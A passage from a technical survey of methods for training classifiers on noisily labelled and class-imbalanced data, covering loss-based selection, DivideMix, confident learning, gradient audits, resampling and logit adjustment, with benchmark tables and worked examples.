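These guarantees are a poor guide to experimental results. In a standard test on CIFAR-10, 40% of the labels in each of five classes are changed to a similar class, such as from truck to automobile. The true label is still the most likely one, so MAE meets the condition. Yet in the experiments with JAL, MAE scored 57.9% and cross-entropy 73.9%. The "worst" human labels probably break the condition for some images. If each of three workers independently has a 25% chance of mistaking a particular truck for an automobile, it has only a $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$ chance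 of keeping its true label in the "worst" set. The robust losses still beat cross-entropy by 16 to 20 points on this set.

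## Finding, removing and relabelling wrong examples

Robust losses keep every example in the training set and limit the damage a wrong label can do. The alternative is to find the wrongly labelled examples and remove or relabel them.

### Selecting examples by their loss

Small-loss selection relies on networks learning general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. A developer trains a network on all the data for a few epochs, computes the loss of every example and continues training on those with the lowest losses. Suppose the network gives an image of a truck a 90% probability of being a truck and a 1% probability of being a frog. The loss is 0.1 if the label is "truck" and 4.6 if it is "frog". A developer who believes that 40% of the labels are wrong would keep the 60% of examples with the lowest losses. The method also discards some correctly labelled examples that are rare or hard.

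If the network selects a wrongly labelled example, training on it lowers its loss, so the network is more likely to select it again. Co-teaching (Han et al., 2018) therefore trains two networks with different starting weights. In every batch, each network selects the examples on which its loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. A wrongly labelled example that one network has begun to memorise may still have a high loss in the other. This doesn't help when the example has a low loss in both networks.

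DivideMix, from 2020, also trains two networks, but it adapts the cut-off to the data and still uses the images whose labels it rejects. After each epoch, it fits a mixture of two Gaussian curves to the losses. The probability that an example with loss $\ell$ has a correct label is then

$$P(\text{clean} \mid \ell) = \frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(\ell;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}$$

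where curve 1 has the lower mean and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the curves' shares of the data. Suppose 60% of the examples belong to a curve with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, and 40% to one with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.2. A loss of 0.3 is two standard deviations from either mean, and the formula gives a 75% chance that the label is correct.

Training is then semi-supervised, which means that it uses labelled and unlabelled images together. For an image that is probably labelled correctly, the target is a blend of the recorded label $\tilde y$ and the networks' own prediction $q$:

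$$y^{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\tilde y + (1-\lambda)\,q, \qquad \lambda = P(\text{clean} \mid \ell)$$

For the other images, DivideMix ignores the label and uses only the prediction.

### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, estimates how many labels are wrong and which classes are mislabelled as which others. It usually uses a network's predictions for images that the network was not trained on. A developer can get these by splitting the data into four parts and training four networks, leaving out a different part each time.

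The method sets each class's threshold to the average probability that the networks predict for that class over all images with that label. An image counts as a truck if its predicted probability of being a truck exceeds the truck threshold. If several classes exceed their thresholds, the method chooses the most probable one. Suppose the thresholds are 70% for trucks and 90% for automobiles. An image labelled "automobile" with a 75% probability of being a truck counts as a mislabelled truck. An image labelled "truck" with an 80% probability of being an automobile does not count as an error, because 80% is below the average for images labelled "automobile".

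The counts fill a table with a row for each recorded label and a column for each estimated true class. They omit images that exceed no threshold, so the method scales each row up to the full number of images with that label. If 5,000 images are labelled "automobile" and the method counts 3,600 of them as automobiles and 400 as trucks, it estimates that 500 of the 5,000 are trucks. Dividing the table by the size of the dataset gives the joint distribution of recorded and true labels, which determines the transition matrix $T$. In one version of the method, the developer removes the estimated number of errors from each class, starting with the images whose recorded label has the lowest predicted probability.

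### What followed DivideMix

Most later methods keep the basic design of DivideMix but change how they separate the examples or choose the new targets. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) compares several of them on human labels and introduces TRACE, an add-on to existing methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10N "worst" | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.7% | 47.8% |
| Co-teaching (2018) | 62.3% | 40.5% |
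| DivideMix (2020) | 89.2% | 55.2% |
| RankMatch (2023) | 92.8% | 65.2% |
| ANNE (2025) | 93.0% | 66.0% |
| ANNE with TRACE (2026) | 93.5% | 66.6% |

The best robust losses reached about 82% and 60% on the same labels, though with other networks. Such comparisons across papers are rough. For example, *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.3% for co-teaching on the "worst" labels, 21 points higher than the figure in the table.

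Fan and Li criticise DivideMix for giving the network's prediction a weight of $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the label's weight. Lowering the label's weight automatically raises the prediction's, even though the network learned from the same wrong labels. TRACE scores the label and the prediction separately. If the label's score is 0.2 and the prediction's score is 0.5, the label gets a weight of 0.2 and the prediction gets $(1-0.2)\times0.5 = 0.4$, instead of the 0.8 it would get in DivideMix. The weights add up to 0.6, so the example also counts for less in training.

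As evidence, Fan and Li examined CIFAR-100N images whose labels had a high probability of being correct according to their losses. The network's prediction matched the recorded label 99.7% of the time but was correct for only 74.7% of the images. This is a serious failure, but scoring the label and the prediction separately would not fix it, because separating them makes no difference when they agree. The figures suggest that the network had already learned many of the errors, so their losses looked normal. That may be why TRACE adds only about half a point on average to each method on the human labels.

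### Auditing a finished model

Small losses are of little use once a network has memorised its labels, because wrong labels then have small losses too. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, look at the gradient of each example instead. In a linear layer, this gradient combines the layer's input, which depends on what the image shows, with an error signal that depends on the label. Memorising a label shrinks the error signal but leaves much of the gradient's pattern across the parameters intact. The audit removes the size and keeps the pattern:

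$$q_i(y) = \frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y)\rVert_1}$$

Here $g_i(y)$ is the gradient of example $i$ in the last few blocks of the network, computed as if its label were $y$. Let $\mu_c$ be the average pattern of all examples labelled $c$, and let $r_i(y,c)$ be the cosine similarity between $q_i(y)$ and $\mu_c$. The margin measures how much better the example fits its label's average than any other class's:

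$$m_i(y) = r_i(y,y) - \max_{c\neq y} r_i(y,c)$$

The audit finds the other class $a_i$ whose average is most similar to the example's pattern, then recomputes the gradient with $a_i$ as the label. It flags the example if $m_i(a_i) > m_i(\tilde y_i)$. For example, a cat labelled "dog" has the layer inputs of a cat and the error signal of a dog, so it fits neither class well. With the label "cat", both match those of other cats.

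Li and colleagues tested this on a ViT-S, a small vision transformer. They took a public version pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on noisy labels for 40 epochs. On the "worst" CIFAR-10N labels, the network reproduced 99% of the errors, so checking for disagreement between prediction and label found 1% of them. The audit flagged 72% of the wrong labels. Li and colleagues then retrained without the flagged examples and, as a control, without the same number of randomly chosen examples.

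| Labels | Wrong before | Removed | Wrong among removed | Original accuracy | Flagged removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N "worst" | 40.2% | 29.8% | 97.5% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 20.0% | 19.3% | 98.2% | 90.6% | 98.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 20.6% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 75.7% | 68.9% |
| Food-101, uniform | 40.0% | 40.2% | 92.7% | 69.1% | 86.3% | 68.0% |
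| Food-101N, web | 18.4% | 14.2% | 72.6% | 80.3% | 82.2% | 79.9% |

The gain depends on how many wrong labels the audit removes and how many good examples it removes with them. On the "worst" labels, the removals cut the noise rate from 40% to about 16%. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs labelled by web search, they cut it from 18% to about 9%, and more than a quarter of the photographs removed had correct labels. Accuracy rose by 17 points on Food-101 with simulated errors, so the subject matter isn't the problem. The audit also gained 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform noise, so Food-101N's lower noise rate isn't a full explanation either. A likely reason is that a photograph mislabelled by a web search may show none of the 101 dishes. Changing its label to another dish may therefore not improve the fit, which is what the audit tests for.

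On CIFAR-100N, about 35% of the label errors confuse classes in the same broad category, such as two kinds of tree. The audit flagged only 28% of these, compared with 54% of the other errors.

The large gains are partly due to a weak starting point, because Li and colleagues deliberately trained well past the epoch with the best test accuracy. Early stopping would have reduced the harm from the wrong labels and made them easier to find. On the "worst" labels, the plain loss after two epochs separates wrong from right labels with an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.965 for the audit of the final model. The audit is therefore most useful to someone who receives a finished model with its training data. It takes 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while confident learning needs four more training runs. Retraining after confident learning gave 90.5% on the "worst" labels, slightly more than retraining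 after the audit, but the two methods performed equally well on average over 11 datasets. On text, the audit's average AUROC was only 0.72, and Li and colleagues have not yet tested retraining on text.

### A benchmark of detectors

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares detectors that use only the network's outputs during training. It describes each detector by three choices: whether the network trained on the examples it judges, how to measure disagreement with the label, and how to combine the results from different epochs. It tests combinations of these choices, along with versions of confident learning, on ten image settings and seven tabular datasets. Each detector ranks the examples by suspicion, flags as many as there are wrong labels, and is scored by the share of wrong labels it misses.

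The most reliable detector averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then compares the label with its strongest rival:

$$S_i = \max_{k\neq\tilde y_i}\log \bar p_{i,k} - \log \bar p_{i,\tilde y_i}$$

| Detector | CIFAR-10, uniform 20% | CIFAR-100, pair flips 20% | CIFAR-10N "worst" | Clothing1M | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the last epoch | 9.0% | 49.3% | 15.8% | 32.3% | 43.8% |
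| Confident learning, one version | 9.3% | 63.1% | 16.5% | 38.4% | 44.7% |
| Averaged probabilities, loss | 7.6% | 41.4% | 15.4% | 31.6% | 33.1% |
| Averaged probabilities, margin | 7.2% | 17.7% | 12.6% | 28.4% | 35.1% |

The margin helps most with pair flips, where each class's wrong labels all come from one other class. If a label's predicted probability is 20%, its loss is 1.6 whether the remaining 80% is spread over many classes or mostly on one. The margin is positive only if another class exceeds 20%, so it separates images that are merely difficult from those that look like another class.

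On a dataset of human movements, this detector missed 8.3% of the errors, while the best detector missed 3.9%, so Pickler and colleagues are too generous in calling it near-optimal in all 17 settings. Every detector also does poorly when most of the labels in a class are wrong. One Clothing1M class has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most detectors did no better than chance on it.

Confident learning's low rank seems to conflict with its good results in the audit study, but training length may explain the difference. Pickler and colleagues generally stopped training before the network had memorised much, so its predictions for the training images were still informative. Training separate networks on less data therefore brought little benefit.

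The benchmark assumes that a specialist relabels every flagged example correctly. A false alarm then only wastes the specialist's time, and the remaining noise is the original noise rate times the share of wrong labels that the detector misses. For the best detector on the "worst" labels, this is $40.2\% \times 12.6\% \approx 5\%$. If the relabelling had an error rate of 17%, the same as a single CIFAR-10N worker's, it would leave a further $40.2\% \times 17\% \approx 7\%$ of the dataset mislabelled.

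Pickler and colleagues argue that such errors would affect all detectors equally if the errors were independent of the detector. But a detector that flags more ambiguous images gives the annotator a harder job, and some images are much harder to label than others. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. When Li and colleagues drew one of these labels at random per image, 62% of the wrong labels were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the true class, compared with only 10% of the correct labels.

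### Weights learned from a small clean set

If a developer has a few correctly labelled examples, training can use them to set the weights of all the others. Ren and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name L2RW. Each step begins with a trial update of the network's parameters $\theta$, using the current weights $w_i$:

$$\hat\theta(w) = \theta - \eta\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

The method then measures the trial network's loss $L_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean examples and changes each weight in the direction that lowers it. By the chain rule,

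$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{clean}}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta)$$

An example gains weight if its gradient points in a similar direction to the clean set's gradient, and loses weight if the two conflict. The method then discards the trial update and makes a real one with the new weights. MW-Net, a 2019 variant, trains a small network to turn an example's loss into a weight.

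Zhang and colleagues show that this filtering can weaken during training. For very wide networks and two classes that are easy to separate, they prove that the weights of wrong examples first fall to zero and stay there while the network learns the clean set. Once the network fits the clean set, $\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$ is close to zero, so small errors in the calculation can dominate and wrong examples can regain weight. They instead compare the network's internal features for each example with those of the clean examples, because this signal does not vanish as the clean loss falls.

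With 2,000 clean examples, this method reached 73.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when 40% of labels had been changed to a similar class. Co-teaching reached 47.7% and FINE, the best competing method, reached 61.7%, but neither uses clean labels. With 50% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the new method had no advantage over FINE.

A clean set can be more useful for estimating the transition matrix than for reweighting examples. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, gave several methods 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. With 40% uniform noise, L2RW and MW-Net, which use the clean images to reweight examples, reached 78.0% and 71.6% accuracy. GLC, which uses them to estimate the matrix, reached 86.2% and took about a fifth of L2RW's training time. DivideMix reached 85.2% without relying on a clean set. The simulated noise favours GLC, because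 a single matrix describes it exactly. Nguyen and Ta's own method, which uses the clean images to train a second network that corrects labels, did best, at 89.6%.

### Pre-training without labels

Self-supervised pre-training avoids wrong labels by learning features from the images alone. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give the two copies similar features, while giving different images different features. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) applied SimCLR to the training images, then trained the network on the noisy labels as usual for ten epochs.

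| Labels | From scratch | After SimCLR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 83.3% | 88.6% | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 40% | 73.0% | 82.8% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 80% | 27.3% | 57.2% | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-10N "worst" | 72.7% | 78.7% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 56.2% | 59.4% | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100N | 43.9% | 47.6% | 3.7 |

Pre-training clearly protects against heavy uniform noise. With human labelling errors, it helps barely more than it does with clean labels, so most of that gain may come from better features. The human-label tests used 50 epochs of pre-training instead of 100, but Szczecina and colleagues found that 50 epochs gave most of the benefit.

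ImageNet pre-training did about as well as SimCLR up to 40% uniform noise, but reached only 33.7% at 80% noise. The experiments include no comparison with co-teaching, DivideMix or robust losses, so they do not establish that pre-training can replace special methods for noisy labels. A developer can also combine the approaches. In the audit study, removing wrong labels still helped a pretrained network considerably.

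### Wrong labels in test sets

Wrong labels in a test set can make the worse of two models look better. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test labels that are wrong, $A$ a model's accuracy on the correctly labelled images and $B$ the share of mislabelled images on which it predicts the recorded, wrong label. Its measured accuracy is

$$(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon B$$

A model therefore gets credit for repeating the annotators' mistakes. Take two hypothetical models and a test set with 5% wrong labels, close to the error rate of a single CIFAR-10H annotator:

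| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labelled images | 96% | 94% |
| Mislabelled images: predicts the true class | 80% | 40% |
| Mislabelled images: predicts the recorded class | 10% | 60% |
| Measured accuracy | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| True accuracy | 95.2% | 91.3% |

Mislabelling even 1% of a test set can reverse the ranking of two models whose true accuracies are within a few tenths of a percentage point. As with training labels, uniform errors would not reverse the ranking in expectation. The risk is greatest when the test labels come from the same annotators or web searches as the training labels, because a model can then learn to reproduce their errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) drew attention to the problem.

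The detectors described above can find suspect test labels, but deleting every image they flag would introduce another bias. A detector flags images whose labels conflict with its network's predictions, so deleting them removes many of that network's own errors and favours similar models. Having people check the flagged images avoids much of this bias, because correctly labelled images stay in the test set.

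## Class weights, resampling and adjusted outputs for unequal classes

Correcting labels does not fix class imbalance. A classifier trained on correctly labelled data from 9,900 healthy patients and 100 sick ones can still predict "healthy" for nearly everyone. The usual remedies increase the rare class's influence on training or adjust the model's outputs afterwards. Only some are designed to optimise balanced accuracy, and most change what a predicted probability means.

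### The effect of rebalancing on predicted probabilities

Let $\pi$ be the share of positive cases in the training data. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid 1)}{P(x\mid 0)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Rebalancing the data to 1:1 leaves the first factor unchanged and replaces the second with 1. This multiplies the odds by $(1-\pi)/\pi$, which is 99 when 1% of cases are positive. A patient with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1:9. After rebalancing, the odds are 99:9, or 11:1, and the model predicts a risk of 91.7%.

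| True risk | Risk after 1:1 rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 50.0% |
| 5% | 83.9% |
| 10% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 99.0% |

Rebalancing doesn't change how a model that fits the data perfectly ranks patients, so its AUROC stays the same, but it does change which patients fall above a given threshold. A threshold of 50% on the rebalanced model selects exactly the patients whose true risk exceeds 1%, so a developer could get the same decisions by training on the original data and lowering the threshold to 1%.

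That 1% threshold is right if missing a sick patient is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy uses this ratio, because it gives each of the 100 sick patients 99 times the weight of a healthy one. If the real ratio is nine to one, the right threshold is 10%, and the rebalanced model wrongly flags everyone whose risk is between 1% and 10%.

A developer who knows the original proportions can undo the shift. If $p'$ is the rebalanced model's probability, the corrected one is

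$$p = \frac{p'\,\pi}{p'\,\pi + (1-p')(1-\pi)}$$

With $p' = 0.917$ and $\pi = 0.01$, this gives 10% again. The formula requires that rebalancing changed only the class proportions and that the model fitted the rebalanced data well.

### Class weights and resampling

Inverse-frequency weighting multiplies the loss of every example in class $k$ by

$$w_k = \frac{n}{K\,n_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $n_k$ the number in class $k$ and $K$ the number of classes. Among the 10,000 patients, each sick one gets a weight of 50 and each healthy one 0.505. The training objective is then the plain mean of the classes' average losses. With unlimited data, as *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) notes, this optimises balanced accuracy. In large networks the weights can lose much of their effect as training continues.

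*Class-Weighted Classification* (Xu, Dan and colleagues, 2020) proves that for two classes with weights $q_0$ and $q_1$, the best classifier predicts "positive" when the true probability exceeds $q_0/(q_0+q_1)$. For the weights above, that is $0.505/50.505$, or 1%. Xu and colleagues also show that training with the wrong weights leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Their upper limit on the excess weighted error grows with $q_0+q_1$, because larger weights make the result depend more on a few patients, here 100. That sum is 25 times as large here as without weighting.

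The class-balanced loss, introduced in 2019, uses milder weights than inverse class frequency, on the assumption that each new example of a class partly repeats the information in earlier ones. The weight for a class with $n_k$ examples is proportional to $(1-\beta)/(1-\beta^{n_k})$, with $\beta$ just below 1. At $\beta = 0.999$, a class with 10 images gets about 100 times the weight of one with 10,000, compared with 1,000 times under inverse-frequency weighting.

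Random oversampling draws sick patients repeatedly until there are 9,900 of them, so each appears 99 times on average. This gives the same average objective as inverse-frequency weights. Random undersampling keeps 100 healthy patients and discards the other 9,800. It also has the same average objective, but the model learns from only 200 people.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, invents new examples. It picks a minority example $x_i$, then one of its nearest minority neighbours $x_j$ (usually from the closest five), and places a new point at random on the line between them:

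$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad u \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

SMOTE's interpolated points spread the rare class over a wider region than exact copies would. But a point halfway between two sick patients may describe a healthy patient, or no possible patient if a feature is a category such as blood type. SMOTE therefore changes the distribution of features within the rare class as well as how common the class is, so it targets balanced accuracy only approximately.

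Balanced accuracy is an average over classes, so a model can score well on it and still do badly on one class. Xu and colleagues propose minimising the worst case over a set of class weights. They tested this with logistic regression on Covertype, which has seven types of forest. The highest error rate of any class was 51.1% with ordinary training, 53.3% with balanced weights and 49.1% with the better of their two robust objectives. Compared with ordinary training, the robust objective lowered the worst class's error by only two percentage points and raised the average error from 32.8% to 39.8%.

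### Margins and adjusted scores

Focal loss, from 2017, gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies with confidence. If $p$ is the probability of the labelled class, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With the common choice $\gamma = 2$, focal loss multiplies an example's cross-entropy by 0.01 when the predicted probability of the true class is $p = 0.9$, and by 0.81 when $p = 0.1$. This factor doesn't depend on class frequencies, so a rare class gains relative weight only to the extent that its examples are hard. With unlimited data, a model trained with focal loss predicts the same class as one trained with cross-entropy, so focal loss does not target balanced accuracy.

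The label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM) subtracts a margin from the labelled class's score during training:

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_y-\Delta_y}}{e^{z_y-\Delta_y}+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{z_k}}, \qquad \Delta_y = \frac{C}{n_y^{1/4}}$$

LDAM requires the network to favour the labelled class over the others by a larger margin when that class is small. The margin is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the class's size, a rule that comes from a theoretical limit on the error, according to *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023). In ImageNet-LT, a standard test with between 5 and 1,280 training photographs per class, the smallest class's margin is four times the largest one's. LDAM does not target balanced accuracy either, because its margin does not depend on the size of the rival class. Cancelling the class proportions requires an offset between two classes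 equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes.

Two papers from July 2020 arrived at a loss that does meet this condition. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, call it balanced softmax:

$$-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_k n_k\,e^{z_k}}$$

Multiplying by $n_k$ is the same as adding $\log n_k$ to each score $z_k$. If one class has 100 times as many images as another, its score gets $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ more. This added term accounts for class frequency during training, so $z_k$ only needs to reflect what the image looks like. At prediction time, the developer leaves out the added term and picks the class with the highest $z_k$.

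Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, proposed the same kind of loss and a version that needs no special training. It takes a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy and predicts

$$\arg\max_k \;\bigl(z_k - \tau\log\pi_k\bigr)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the training data and $\tau$ is usually 1. In the earlier example, where a picture's appearance favoured the rare class by ten to one but the model gave that class a probability of only 9%, the adjustment raises the probability to 91%. Both versions are "Fisher consistent" for the balanced error, which means that with unlimited data they give the classifier with the lowest balanced error.

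The adjustment is also easy to reverse or adapt to other class proportions. If the developer knows the proportions $\pi_k^{\text{use}}$ in the data the model will be used on, adding $\log\pi_k^{\text{use}}$ to the adjusted score for class $k$ fits the predictions to those proportions instead of to equal classes.

The adjustment has two requirements. First, the network's original probabilities must be right for the training distribution, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses. If an overconfident network's scores are twice as far apart as they should be, subtracting $\log\pi_k$ removes only half of the bias, and removing all of it would require $\tau = 2$. Second, each class must look the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this often fails for rare classes, because a handful of training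 images represents the class poorly.

Ren and colleagues also connect their loss to LDAM. Their version of the margin theory gives a loss with $n_k^{1/4}$ in place of $n_k$, but an exponent of 1, which follows from Bayes' rule, worked best in their experiments. They suggest that the theoretical bound may be too loose to give the right exponent.

Balancing the classes by resampling and also using balanced softmax can overcorrect, because the loss subtracts a frequency advantage that the data no longer have. With classes originally at 99:1, an image that looks equally like both would get odds of 99:1 in favour of the rare class. Ren and colleagues found that this combination can worsen performance. Some resampling may still help when a class is so rare that it hardly ever appears in a batch. In LVIS, a set of labelled objects in photographs, the largest class has 26,148 times as many examples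 as the smallest. For such data, Ren and colleagues learn the sampling rates during training instead of equalising the classes.

Kang and colleagues introduced classifier retraining in 2019. The developer first trains the whole network on the original data, then freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on equal numbers of examples from each class. The method relies on the assumption that imbalance distorts the final decision more than the features computed by the earlier layers.

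| Method | Targets balanced accuracy with unlimited data? |
|---|---|
| Inverse-frequency weights | Yes |
| Class-balanced loss (2019) | Partly, because its weights are milder |
| Random over- or undersampling to equal classes | Yes |
| SMOTE to equal classes | Approximately |
| Focal loss | No |
| LDAM | No |
| Balanced softmax and logit adjustment | Yes |
| Classifier retraining on balanced data | Yes, given the frozen features |

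### Resampling in clinical risk models

Doctors often need the probability itself, to decide on a treatment or to tell a patient the risk. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested resampling on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. The share of cases with the outcome of interest ranged from 1.9% to 34.9% across the datasets. The models included logistic regression, several kinds of tree ensemble and a neural network. The researchers trained each model on the original data and on data balanced to 1:1 by random oversampling, random undersampling or SMOTE. They left the test data at their original proportions.

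None of the three improved discrimination overall. The typical change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 for SMOTE. Brier scores worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. These scores include only the error in the positive class's probability, so with two classes they equal half the sum defined earlier.

The damage in single datasets could be much larger. In one, 4% of people had undiagnosed type 2 diabetes. A tree ensemble (XGBoost) ranked people by risk equally well with the original data, random oversampling and random undersampling, with an AUROC of 0.83 each time. But its Brier score rose from 0.027 to 0.162 after oversampling and 0.184 after undersampling. Its risk estimates were then worse than assigning everyone the average risk of 4%, which would score about 0.04.

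Bayes' rule predicts the size of this error. The study reports a calibration intercept, which measures how far off the predicted log-odds are. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. If 1:1 resampling only multiplies the odds by $(1-\pi)/\pi$, the intercept should be $-\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$.

| Outcome and model | Share with outcome | Predicted | Original data | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
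|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

The prediction is close for undersampling in all four rows, and for all three methods with logistic regression. It fails for some of the tree ensembles after oversampling or SMOTE, probably because a flexible model can fit the copied or invented cases so closely that few new patients resemble them, and predicted risks then rise less. The formula can also fail after undersampling. For weekly hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) in type 1 diabetes, it gives −2.24, but XGBoost had an intercept of only −1.02.

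One comparison in the study has a poor baseline. The model for cardiovascular death, which occurred in about 3% of patients, had an intercept of −3.30 before any resampling. Balanced class weights would produce roughly that intercept, so the model may already have included a correction for class imbalance.

Resampling clearly improved the ranking in only one case, hypoglycaemia in intensive care, where undersampling raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. The dataset had 3.7 million measurements, so discarding most of the negative ones still left enough to train on. But the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and precision-recall AUC, which gives more weight to the cases the model ranks as riskiest, fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

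### Does recalibration rescue resampling?

Liu (2026) viewed SMOTE more favourably in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*. The experiments used two kinds of tree ensemble and five public datasets with 1.9 to 70 negatives per positive. The table gives averages over all datasets and both kinds of ensemble. F1, calculated at a threshold of 50%, combines the share of positives that the model detects with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

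| Training | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.114 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.108 | 0.848 | 0.511 |

SMOTE raised AUROC by 0.017 in Liu's study and lowered it by 0.01 in the clinical study. Since a change in class proportions alone does not change the ranking, both effects must come from limited data or from the way each algorithm fits them. A third of the clinical models were logistic regressions, in which rebalancing mostly shifts every score by the same amount. Liu used only tree ensembles with largely default settings, which leave more room for improvement. But most of the tree ensembles in the clinical study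 gained nothing from SMOTE either, so model type does not fully explain the difference between the studies.

How the results are averaged may matter more. Andersen and colleagues report medians, which a single unusual dataset barely affects. Liu reports means over five datasets, the most imbalanced of which has only 34 positive examples. A gain of 0.085 on that dataset alone would raise the mean by 0.017. SMOTE may well help a tree ensemble rank cases when positives are that scarce, but the evidence for a general benefit is weak.

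Platt scaling repairs the probabilities. It takes the model's score $s$ on held-out data with the original class proportions and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

After SMOTE, this cut the calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021, below the 0.052 of the model trained on the original data. Liu concludes that developers can resample and then recalibrate. The formula for reversing a change in class proportions did not work for SMOTE, and Liu attributes this to the invented examples changing the appearance of the rare class.

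Recalibration answers the objection that resampling ruins the probabilities, but it leaves no reason to resample. After Platt scaling, the SMOTE model has an AUROC of 0.848 and an F1 score of 0.511, both slightly below those of the model trained on the original data. Part of the loss comes from setting aside 30% of the training data for recalibration. The SMOTE model's lower calibration error does not favour SMOTE either, because Liu did not apply Platt scaling to the original model, whose calibration would probably have improved too. The F1 comparison is similarly incomplete, since lowering the original model's threshold could also have raised its score.

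Recalibration may not always work, either. Andersen and colleagues did not test it thoroughly, but they cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration could not fully correct resampled models. If people will use a model's probabilities, it is simpler to train on the original data, recalibrate if necessary and choose the threshold according to how serious each type of error is. Undersampling can still be worthwhile to save computing time on very large datasets, and the correction formula then applies.

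### Pretrained image models

The usual image-recognition benchmarks favour methods that correct for class imbalance, because their training classes are unequal in size and their test classes are equal. In *LIFT+*, Shi, Wei and Li (2025) compared losses on CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs. They froze the pretrained network and trained only added parameters, which made up less than 1% of the total. "Head" classes have more than 100 training images and "tail" classes have fewer than 20. The Places-LT benchmark has 365 kinds of scene, with 5 to 4,980 images each.

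| Loss | ImageNet-LT, all | Head | Tail | Places-LT, all | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.1% | 86.0% | 43.3% | 41.8% | 56.3% | 24.8% |
| Focal loss | 72.2% | 85.3% | 45.3% | 42.3% | 55.8% | 26.7% |
| LDAM | 70.0% | 86.1% | 35.0% | 40.5% | 56.7% | 20.8% |
| Class-balanced loss | 76.8% | 82.2% | 63.5% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 43.0% |
| Logit adjustment | 78.3% | 81.0% | 73.4% | 52.1% | 51.5% | 51.7% |

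The results closely match the theory. Focal loss and LDAM, which do not target balanced accuracy, perform about as well as cross-entropy or worse. Logit adjustment raises accuracy on the tail classes of ImageNet-LT by 30 percentage points and lowers it on the head classes by 5.

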